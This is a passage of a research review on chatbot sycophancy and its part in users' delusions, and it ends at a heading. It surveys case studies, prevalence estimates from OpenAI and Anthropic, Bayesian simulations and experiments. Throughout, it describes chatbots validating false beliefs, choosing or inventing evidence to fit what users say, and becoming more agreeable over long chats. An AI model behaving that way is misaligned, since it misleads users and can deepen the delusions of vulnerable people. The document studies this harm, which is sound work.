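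The high share of first-episode patients may have more ordinary explanations. People in a first episode tend to be young, and young people may use chatbots more. Doctors may also take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have treated for ten years, and so be more likely to record ChatGPT use. The 61% also doesn't mean that chatbots caused most of these first episodes. A Chinese news report by 刘 (2026), *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状*, breaks down all the cases by the four roles that Torous and his colleagues proposed. The chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of cases, the object of the delusion in 21%, and a catalyst in about 11%, or three patients. So at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients either already had symptoms that the chatbot made worse or fell into another category.

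The Vanderbilt reviewers did not class the chatbot as a co-author in any of their cases, but the donated logs are full of theories and prophecies that a user and a chatbot developed together. The difference may arise because the reviewers read medical records rather than chat logs. If a doctor writes that a patient "talks to ChatGPT about being chosen", a reader cannot tell who first suggested the idea.

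Twenty-four of the 28 patients came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers link this to the model's sycophancy. If cases had arrived at a steady rate, about 16 would have come after the release. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to hear about the problem, so the excess does not show that GPT-4o was worse than its predecessors.

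The hospital study has diagnoses and the Stanford-led study has transcripts, but neither has both. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. If the records show when symptoms began, the researchers could check whether the chatbot's encouragement came first.

### How often such chats occur

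Companies that run chatbots can count cases across all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed, since people who are already ill use it too. It may also miss people like Brooks, who had one elaborate false belief and could otherwise hold a coherent conversation.

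OpenAI warns that its detection produces false alarms, and with something this rare they can outnumber the real cases. Hypothetically, if 1 user in 10,000 really showed such signs, a detector that found nine in ten of them and wrongly flagged 6 of every 10,000 other users would report a rate of about 0.07%. About six out of every seven people it flagged would be false alarms.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the question of shared delusion because it rates what the chatbot said. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's view of reality, and rated that potential severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or made up information. It found severe potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, it found signs that a user had adopted a distorted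 belief, such as ending a relationship because of it, and most of these users continued to hold the belief.

The study also somewhat supports the account of mutual influence, using a sample not selected for delusions. When Claude's replies risked distorting the user's view of reality, Claude was usually validating what the user already thought and rarely inventing something. Users most often sought this validation and built on it, and in most groups of such conversations the distortion grew as the chat went on. Users seldom checked their beliefs against anything outside the chat.

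One version of Claude screened the conversations, another rated them, and a third wrote most of the replies being judged, so their errors may be correlated. If all three make the same mistakes about what counts as delusional, the first two will miss the cases that the third also missed. When the researchers compared Claude's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of severity. But on a four-level scale, random ratings would come that close more than 60% of the time, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers also think their count of adopted beliefs is probably a minimum, since a user may act on a belief without telling Claude.

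OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who seemed unwell, while Anthropic's 0.076% is the share of conversations in which the chatbot may have misled someone. Vanderbilt's 0.013% is a share of psychiatric patients, and includes only those whose doctors had written something about AI. Because the three figures measure different things, none corroborates the others. In all three, the problem is rare in proportion, but the numbers of people are still large. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users when Sharma and colleagues wrote, so OpenAI's estimate would mean more than 560,000 people a week, including false alarms.

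The risk also varied by topic. Using a broader measure that includes handing over moral judgements and personal decisions to Claude, Anthropic found at least moderate potential for harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. A programmer can check an answer by running the code, but someone asking what a former partner secretly feels has no such test. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with at least moderate potential to distort reality got a thumbs-up more often than average.

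## Why even a rational user can be misled by an agreeable chatbot

The people who donated their chat logs may already have been reasoning poorly because of illness or lack of sleep, so the logs cannot show whether an agreeable chatbot could mislead someone who reasons well. In February 2026, Chandra and colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington studied that question with a mathematical model. The model's user applies Bayes' rule perfectly, yet she can become almost certain of something false because of what she assumes about how the chatbot picks its evidence. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* presents this result as a formal proof, but the researchers obtained it by simulating conversations.

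### One round of the conversation

The user wants to know which of two hypotheses is true, for example whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous. In the simulations it is safe, and she starts out at 50%. Each round goes as follows:

1. The user states one of the hypotheses. She states each as often as she believes it, so if she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
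2. The chatbot draws two new pieces of data, such as the day's headlines about vaccines. Each favours the true hypothesis with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. When impartial, it picks at random. When flattering, it gives whichever report best supports what the user has just said.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers varied how often the chatbot flatters the user, from 0 to 100% of rounds in steps of ten points. At each setting they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood at any point.

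A report favouring the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true as if it is not (3/5 against 2/5), so it multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, while a report favouring the truth divides them by 1.5. Her final odds therefore depend on the reports only through the difference between the two counts. If she starts at 50%, eleven more reports for the falsehood than for the truth raise her confidence in it to 98.9%, and a twelfth raises it to 99.2%.

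With an impartial chatbot this rarely happens. Each report favours the falsehood 40% of the time, and the chance that such reports ever get twelve ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. This is an instance of a general rule that if a hypothesis is false, the chance that the evidence will ever favour it by more than 1/ε to 1 is at most ε. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) applies the rule to medical trials in which researchers check the data repeatedly. But the rule applies only to people who know how the evidence reached them, and the user in the basic version of the model is naive, meaning that she takes every report for a random pick.

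### How true reports can mislead

Suppose that the chatbot flatters in every round but may report only true data. If the user has stated the falsehood, the chatbot can support her unless both pieces of data favour the truth, which happens 36% of the time. Its report therefore favours the falsehood 64% of the time. If she has stated the truth, its report favours the falsehood only when both pieces do, which happens 16% of the time. Writing p for her current belief in the falsehood, the overall chance of a misleading report is

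0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

This formula and the figures below are calculated from the paper's parameters and are not results reported in the paper. The chance that a report favours the falsehood passes one half when p is about 0.71. Below that point, most reports favour the truth and tend to move her back towards it, while above it most favour the falsehood and she drifts further away. If she starts at 0.5, three more reports for the falsehood than for the truth are enough to raise p to 0.77, which is past that point.

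The table gives the chance that the next report will favour the falsehood, for a user at four levels of belief in it.

| Chatbot | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Always flatters, true data only | 26% | 40% | 50% | 59% |
| Always flatters, free to invent | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

When the user is 20% confident in the falsehood, both flattering chatbots give fewer misleading reports than the impartial one, because she mostly states the truth and the chatbot supports what she says. Flattery speeds up learning for a user who already leans towards the truth, but pushes a user who leans the wrong way further from it. As a result, some simulated users quickly become sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. Even with a flattering chatbot that says nothing untrue, about 15% of naive users who started at 50% would at some point reach 99%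 confidence in the falsehood if the conversation could go on forever. That is nearly 20 times the figure for an impartial chatbot.

The turning point is higher when the chatbot flatters less often. It is 92% for a chatbot that flatters in half of the rounds, and there is no turning point if the rate is below about 42%. A chatbot below that rate can still do some damage, because it raises the chance of a misleading report above 40% whenever the user leans towards the falsehood, which makes an unlucky run of reports a little more likely.

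### Naive and informed users

The researchers combined two kinds of chatbot with two kinds of user. An informed user knows that the chatbot may flatter her, but not how often. At first she treats every rate of flattery from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then uses each reply to learn about both the vaccine and the chatbot.

| | Chatbot free to invent | Chatbot limited to true data |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals rise with flattery, to half of all conversations at 100% | Fewer spirals, but clearly more than with an impartial chatbot from a flattery rate of 10% |
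| Informed user | Far fewer spirals; clearly more than with an impartial chatbot at rates of 10% to 50%, then a decline | Still few, but more than with the inventing chatbot; clearly above the impartial level from 20% |

To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood alone, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that invents reports at random, regardless of what the user has said. With naive users, it caused fewer spirals at every rate than the flatterer that invents reports. If neither chatbot ever reports real data, the parameters imply spirals in about 23% of conversations with the random inventor and 50% with the flatterer. A random falsehood may push the user either way, and the next one doesn't depend on what she has come to believe.

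An informed user is in most danger from moderate flattery. A chatbot that invents support in every round agrees with everything she says. An impartial one would agree with at most 60% of her statements on average, and the chance that it would agree with a true statement ten times in a row is only 0.6%. She soon realizes that the chatbot always flatters her, so she ignores it and her confidence stays near 50%. When the chatbot flatters her in only some rounds, its other reports are honest and she is right to give them weight. But she cannot tell which reports are honest, so a run of flattering ones can mislead her.

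A flattering chatbot is more dangerous to an informed user if it tells only the truth than if it invents facts. Even when it flatters in every round, the truthful chatbot has to contradict her whenever both pieces of data go against her, and this occasional disagreement makes it look independent. It supports 84% of her true statements and 64% of her false ones, so it has a 17% chance of agreeing with ten true statements in a row. The researchers suspect that flattery is harder to detect in selected facts than in invented ones.

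A user who knew for certain that a chatbot always flattered her but never made anything up could still learn from it. Its agreement should multiply the odds that her claim is true by 1.31 (84% divided by 64%), instead of the 1.5 for an impartial source. Its disagreement should divide those odds by 2.25 instead of 1.5, because it means that neither piece of data supported her. An objection from a habitual flatterer is therefore stronger evidence than one from an impartial source, and a user who argues the chatbot out of its objection discards the most informative response it has given.

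Being wary of a chatbot does not always protect a user in practice. The Decoder describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who had noticed that a chatbot was flattering him but still came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and increased his ketamine use on its advice.

### What a listener who knows the method can be led to do

Economists had already studied how selected evidence affects a listener who expects it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the outcome honestly. He wins the most convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to 30 who are guilty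 and 30 who are not. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, so he puts the chance of guilt at 50% for each of these 60 people and convicts them all.

Her beliefs remain correct on average. She is 50% sure that each of 60 defendants is guilty and certain that the other 40 are innocent, for an average of 30%. Bayes' rule fixes that average, but the prosecutor can still influence how her beliefs vary between defendants. He does so in a way that brings as many cases as possible just up to her threshold for convicting. His success depends on how low that threshold is. If she convicted only at 99% certainty, he could get at most 0.4% of innocent defendants convicted, compared with 43% when she convicts at 50%.

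The chatbot in the Chandra model supports whatever the user has just said, whereas the prosecutor seeks a particular verdict. But the threshold matters in both cases. By the rule from medical trials, an informed user can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the rates of flattery she considered possible. With an impartial chatbot, this already happens in just under 0.8% of conversations. The effect on informed users is therefore real but small, and the researchers describe some of the increases as small. They respond by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

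People also act on much less than 99% confidence. A parent might cancel a vaccination at 70%, and under the same rule, up to 43% of informed users could be misled past that threshold at some point. Much of this would be bad luck, since even an impartial chatbot would take 30% of users past 70% at least briefly. The simulations count only near-certainty, so they leave out most of the mistaken decisions a user could make at lower confidence.

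The Decoder reports that the researchers see their ideal user as an upper limit on human robustness, so real people should do worse. This doesn't quite follow, because the naive user reasons perfectly but from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial. A person who reasons badly but doesn't much trust chatbots may be safer. Someone who never updates on anything a chatbot writes cannot spiral in this model.

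### Evidence from outside the chat

The simulated user gets information only from the chatbot. Suppose that in every round she also sees one true piece of data, chosen at random from another source, and gives it the same weight as the chatbot's reports. With the chatbot that always flatters but never invents data, the turning point then rises from 71% to 92%. With two outside pieces per round, the turning point disappears and she tends towards the truth from any starting point. If the chatbot invents support every time, it would take five outside pieces per round to cancel the effect on a user who was nearly certain. A modest amount of independent evidence therefore helps a great deal against a chatbot that selects true data, but much less against one that invents it.

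Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a harsher conclusion about weak evidence. They describe belief as something that changes continuously, like a ball rolling on a surface with one or two valleys. If the user has no natural tilt either way, their equation is

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H − kμ

Here H is the log-odds of the false belief, and a is the strength of the sycophantic loop, which is how much the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. The constant r is the user's own tendency to return to indecision, μ is the authenticity of the sources the assistant cites, and k is the weight the user gives them. There is one valley, at indecision, until a exceeds 2r. Indecision then becomes unstable, and two valleys form, one on each side.

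With r = 0.5 and a = 2, for example, and without the model's random noise, a user with no evidence settles at about 90% confidence in one view or the other. If she settles on the false one, contrary evidence of strength kμ = 0.5 lowers her confidence only to 87%. Evidence of strength 0.9 lowers it to about 79%, but slightly stronger evidence makes the false view unstable, and she switches to the true one. If people behave like this, a friend whose good argument has almost no visible effect may be more than halfway to persuading her. But nobody has measured a, r or k in a person, so the equation shows only that such a threshold is possible.

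In this model, the user also gets evidence from the sources the assistant cites. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that these sources strengthen the loop if the assistant picks them to suit her. Like the United Nations University article, they suggest testing for this in separate conversations that each lean slightly in a different direction.

### Flattery that changes as the conversation goes on

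Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough estimate of how often leading models are sycophantic, but other tests give very different figures. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested several models on medical questions and found sycophancy in 6.99% of responses in multi-turn conversations and 2.53% of responses to single messages. In the multi-turn conversations, the rate ranged from under 1% for one OpenAI model to 14% for a version of DeepSeek. On SpiralBench, a set of test conversations described in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. These tests define sycophancy in different ways, and none measures quite the behavior in Chandra and colleagues' model, where the chatbot chooses evidence to fit the user's last statement. But at a rate of 7%, a chatbot that kept to true data would have no turning point, and a naive user would be in only slightly more danger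 than with an impartial chatbot.

A single rate of flattery per conversation is also unrealistic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often become more sycophantic when given a history of earlier exchanges. According to *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), the SycEval evaluation found that once a model has given in to a user, it often keeps agreeing in later turns. In the Chandra model, flattery helps a user who leans towards the truth and harms one who leans towards the falsehood. A chatbot that begins honestly and grows more agreeable as the user becomes attached to a false idea would therefore do more harm than one that flatters at the same average rate throughout. It could also deceive an informed user, who would estimate its flattery partly from the honest early replies. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, for example, began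 with sound answers about pi.

### Where the user starts and what she asks about

An even prior suits a question on which someone is undecided, but few people start out 50% sure that they have overturned modern mathematics. The researchers say that a prior closer to the truth lowers the rate of spirals in all conditions without changing the pattern, but this seems to be wrong for a strong enough prior. The following figures, again calculated from the paper's parameters, give the share of naive users who would ever reach 99% confidence in the falsehood if the conversation had no time limit.

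| Initial belief in the falsehood | Impartial chatbot | Flatterer with true data; user states each view as often as she believes it | Flatterer with true data; user always states the false idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 15% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 100% |

A user who starts out 10% confident in an exciting idea and voices her doubts nine times out of ten is slightly safer with the flattering chatbot than with the impartial one, because the flattering chatbot keeps supporting her doubts. But if she raises only the idea itself, 64% of the reports she receives favour it, however little she believes it, and she becomes 99% confident after about 60 rounds on average. Her initial scepticism delays this by fewer than 20 rounds.

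How the user chooses what to say therefore matters far more than what she believed at the start, and the model's rule for that choice is its least realistic part. The rule assumes that people voice doubts in proportion to how strongly they hold them, but people do not usually open a chat to say that their invention is worthless. Brooks voiced his doubts, but each time as a question about the same theory. The calculation also suggests that a user can remove most of the effect of flattery simply by asking for the case against her idea as often as the case for it, as long as the chatbot reports true data.

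The model also favors the chatbot by assuming that it supplies two new pieces of data in every round. A real chatbot may have nothing new to add after the first few replies, and the user can then still reach twelve by counting the same data more than once.

### Two copies of one model in conversation

In the Chandra model, the chatbot has no opinions and cannot become more extreme. Dohnány and colleagues wanted to see whether both sides of a conversation would become more extreme, so they had copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One copy played a user with a given degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot told to act as one of six characters, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the user complaining that colleagues had not invited her to lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message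 from 1 to 10.

In 300 conversations, ten for each pairing of characters, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot, after controlling for each side's own earlier ratings, the pairing and the position in the conversation. If the coefficients are in points on the rating scale, a chatbot message rated one point higher went with a user reply rated 0.37 points higher.

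Positive coefficients mean that each side's paranoia tends to rise with the other's, but they don't by themselves establish amplification. Their product is 0.17, so a one-point rise that passes to the other side and back returns as about a sixth of a point. Paranoia would keep climbing only if each side also retained enough of its own paranoia from one message to the next. If both retained the same share, it would have to exceed about 59%.

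The 0.450 figure is the more trustworthy of the two because a language model receives a paranoid message as text, whether a person or another model wrote it. The simulation is therefore a fair test of how GPT-4o-mini responds to one. But the result also depends partly on the chatbot's instructions. The researchers wrote its characters to imitate what long conversations might plausibly produce, so the simulation cannot show that an ordinary chatbot would turn into one of them.

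The 0.374 describes how a language model behaves when told to play a worried employee, and the researchers accept that this is weak evidence about human thinking. A model that tends to continue in the tone of the previous message will do so in either role, which would produce positive coefficients even if people don't behave this way. The same model also rated the messages, so it may have misread them in ways that favored the copies that wrote them.

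Simulated users can behave differently from real people, which is a further reason for caution. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that in customer-service tasks, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns as a simulated user, compared with 15.3% for humans, and expressed uncertainty twice as often. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent's success rate on retail tasks could change by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) reports large differences between simulated and human conversations in those behaviours. None of these comparisons involved paranoia, but a frightened person is likely to be less polite and less consistent than a customer. A courteous simulated user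 who goes along with whatever the chatbot has written would make people look easier to influence than they are.

Ten turns is also very short compared with real conversations that last weeks. The donated logs in *The Dynamics of Delusion* are better evidence that chatbots influence real users.

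## What agreeable or biased AI does to people's judgement in experiments

Researchers running an experiment, unlike those studying chat logs or simulations, can randomly assign ordinary volunteers to different chatbots, so any later difference in their beliefs is probably due to the chatbot. Batista and Griffiths (2026) did this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with 557 people who had to discover a number rule. Those who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1 found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random examples that fit it.

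### Looking for a number rule

The task adapts one that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two" and test the guess with another example that fits, such as 8, 10, 12. Wason's rule was only that the numbers increase, so 8, 10, 12 also fits his rule, and people take the result as support for a guess that is too narrow. Testing 1, 2, 3 would show them the mistake, because it fits Wason's rule even though the numbers don't go up by two.

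In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The first sequence was always 2, 4, 6. The chatbot chose the other two, following instructions that differed between five groups.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
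|---|---|---|
| From a ready-made list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To fit the rule but break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| No instructions on sequences, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% | not given |
| To fit both the rule and the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions (unmodified GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

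The group shown random sequences made the most discoveries and lost the most confidence. Most people in it still failed, but they generally knew it. In the group whose examples always fitted their guesses, those who failed became 10.5 points more confident. Confidence was also a poor guide to who was right in the disconfirming group. Judging by that group's reported averages, people who found the rule lost roughly 50 points of confidence, while those who missed it lost about 16.

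One likely reason random examples worked better than examples chosen to prove people wrong is that a contradiction still depends on the guess it contradicts. If someone proposes "up by two", the chatbot might answer with 2, 8, 14. This refutes the guess but still rises in equal steps, so the person may guess "equal steps" next. A random sequence such as 18, 4, 10 rules out both rising order and equal steps. A partner who always disagrees may therefore correct fewer errors than a source whose examples don't depend on the user's opinion.

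The clearest result comes from comparing random examples with unmodified GPT-5.1, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. They had planned to compare confirming with disconfirming examples, and expected fewer discoveries with the confirming ones. There were fewer, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. They also report that unmodified GPT-5.1 and the confirming chatbot were statistically equivalent. For discovery rates, their test treated any gap under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That is more than either group's whole discovery rate, so the test shows little except that both groups did badly. The group that received praise did somewhat better than the group with unmodified GPT-5.1, but the difference was only about six people.

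Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random group never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. If the people who quit were the ones failing to find the rule, the random group's discovery rate is too high. But even if 16% of the group gave no final answer and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule, which is four times the rate with unmodified GPT-5.1.

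The choice of rule limits the result more. For anyone who starts from 2, 4, 6, the guess "up by two" is narrower than the rule "all even", so every example that fits the guess also fits the rule, and confirming examples can never expose the mistake. If the rule had been narrower than the guess, such as "even numbers below ten that go up by two", a person who tried 8, 10, 12 would have learned at once that the guess was wrong. Testing a guess with examples that fit it is often sensible, as Batista and Griffiths acknowledge, particularly when the target is rare. Their game also took about five minutes, and nobody was attached to the guess.

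### How each user grows surer while the average stays put

Batista and Griffiths also derive this effect mathematically for a user who reasons perfectly but assumes the chatbot's examples are a fair sample, like the naive user in the Chandra model. Let p(h | d₀) be her belief in a possible rule h after seeing the first example, d₀. She tells the chatbot one rule, h\*, choosing each rule with probability equal to her belief in it.

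An unbiased source ignores h\* and takes its next example, d₁, from the true rule. Over many examples, she comes to favour whichever rule best predicts what she sees, which is the true one if she has thought of it. A sycophantic source instead takes d₁ from the examples that h\* would produce. She updates by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / p(d₁ | d₀)

The denominator is the probability she gave to seeing d₁, averaged over all the rules she thinks possible. This is also the probability that the chatbot will send d₁, because the chatbot draws from h\*, and h\* is a draw from her own beliefs. To find her average belief after the reply, we multiply each possible new belief by the chance of the reply that causes it and add up the results. The two copies of p(d₁ | d₀) cancel, which leaves

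Σ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

where the sum runs over every possible d₁, and the probabilities p(d₁ | h) add up to 1. On average, her belief is what it was before she asked. The true rule does not appear anywhere in the calculation.

An example with invented numbers shows how the average belief can stay the same while individual beliefs change. Suppose 100 users each think "up by two" is 60% likely and "all even" is 40% likely. The true rule is "all even", and a quarter of its examples happen to go up by two. With the sycophantic chatbot, 60 users name "up by two" and get an example that fits it. The other 40 name "all even", and 10 of them get an example that also goes up by two.

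| Chatbot | Users whose belief in "up by two" rises to 86% | Users whose belief falls to 0% | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 70 | 30 | 60% |
| Unbiased | 25 | 75 | 21% |

If the sycophantic conversations continue, about 60 users become almost certain of "up by two" and about 40 of "all even". All of them feel that the evidence has settled the question, but about 40% are right, the same as the probability each of them gave the true rule at the start.

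If the user knew that the chatbot had built d₁ to fit h\*, she would learn nothing from it and stay at 60%. The two-hypothesis simulation by Chandra and colleagues found a milder effect from flatterers limited to true data, because the truth still affected what they could report. The experiment lies between these two cases, because its confirming examples had to fit both the real rule and the guess.

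### A small bias that grows on its way through an AI

An AI can also mislead people when its answers do not depend on theirs. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced how a slight error passed from one group of people to an AI and then to a second group.

Fifty people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

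The network enlarged the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. People had judged only 63% of the sets correctly, so the faces only weakly predicted their answers, and the network could improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. In the extreme case, where there is nothing else to go on, such as guessing the flips of a coin that lands heads 53% of the time, the best strategy is to say heads every time. The researchers confirmed this by training the network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", after which it classified every set as more sad. When they trained it on correct answers with only 3% switched, its bias stayed at 3%.

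Next, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more, and on each one they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change their own. People learned the bias and applied it even before they saw the network's answer to a set. The share of "more sad" first answers averaged 56.3% over these trials and reached 61.4% in the last block of 50.

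At the start of the session, these people had no overall bias and could have noticed the network's. By the end they tended to make the same mistake as the network, so their errors had become correlated with its errors. In Bahrami's experiments on pairs, each person answered privately first, which kept the two judgements independent. Here, answering first kept them independent on any single set of faces, but not over hundreds of sets judged with the same partner.

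To compare this with purely human influence, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group, and did not pass on a measurable bias to the next group. Because they were also less biased than the network, this comparison alone can't show whether an AI has special authority. The researchers therefore ran two more versions with the human and AI labels swapped.

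| Source of the partner's answers | Label participants saw | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants deferred to human answers nearly three times as often when those answers were labelled "AI". The lasting bias depended more on the answers themselves than on the label, although the label also had an effect as the session went on.

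The title refers to feedback loops, but this experiment followed the bias through only one cycle. Nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers to see whether it would be more biased than the first. Unlike the conversational loop that Dohnány and colleagues propose, this loop works through training data, so it could affect people who never discuss their opinions with a chatbot. In another of the experiments, participants looked at pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had drawn financial managers as white men 85% of the time. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

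### Accurate AI improves judgement

The same kind of learning can also reduce error. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Participants worked in turn with three algorithms. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 points too high, and one was wrong by the same amount on average, but sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

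Working with the correct algorithm reduced people's own average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. They again gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it. With the biased algorithm, their estimates moved about two points to the right, a small share of the algorithm's 25-point bias, and their average error hardly changed. In follow-up studies where people used only one algorithm for longer, both effects were larger and grew with time.

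Participants thought the correct algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. So a person who feels that a faulty assistant has had little effect on them may be mistaken, and has less reason to look for an outside check.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Judgements about dots and faces can be checked against correct answers, but people also talk to chatbots about politics and personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, much as discussion does in like-minded groups. A disagreeable chatbot, which challenged their views, had the opposite effect.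 Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot over the disagreeable one and considered it unbiased, while they saw the disagreeable one as highly biased.

The researchers found that one-sided facts in a reply made people more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If that holds elsewhere, developers could keep a chatbot pleasant without making its users overconfident, as long as it gives facts from both sides. It would also mean that the flattery some users watch for is less harmful than one-sided facts.

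*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 people considered personal conflicts. In two, participants imagined being someone whom online forum readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

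People who received approval felt more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points for the imagined conflicts and 1.0 point for the real ones. They were also less willing to make amends, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so, as with the number rule, users were less likely to see information that might have changed their minds.

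Participants trusted the approving chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI wrote every reply. People rated the supposed AI lower, but its replies swayed them as much as the supposed human's did, perhaps because they wanted to accept the verdict anyway. The replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

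Because every participant got either approval or disapproval, Cheng and colleagues cannot say how much of the gap came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them less sure. They considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read neutrality as approval. Their results also do not show whether consulting an agreeable chatbot leaves people worse off than consulting nobody.

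### When agreeable advice still helps

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot made better decisions than a group with no chatbot. They gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing savings or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before deciding.

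The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Users also became more confident, which was partly justified. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

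A likely explanation is that 38% of the considerations still went against the user, and some were new to her. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the benefit shrank, but people still did not end up further apart than those without a chatbot. Sycophancy was therefore harmful, but the useful information outweighed the harm.

This conflicts less with the other experiments than it first appears to. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from models explicitly made to agree or disagree. The tasks also differed. Someone who has just read about a savings problem may lean toward an answer but has no stake in defending it, and three minutes is too short for the chatbot to become more agreeable. Allan Brooks, by contrast, spent three weeks on a discovery he hoped would make him rich.

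The studies also had different results on how much agreement users like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But their ordinary chatbot already agreed with people most of the time, whereas Cheng and Rathje compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one. People may like a chatbot that often agrees with them but dislike one that agrees too much.

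### Dialogues that weaken conspiracy beliefs

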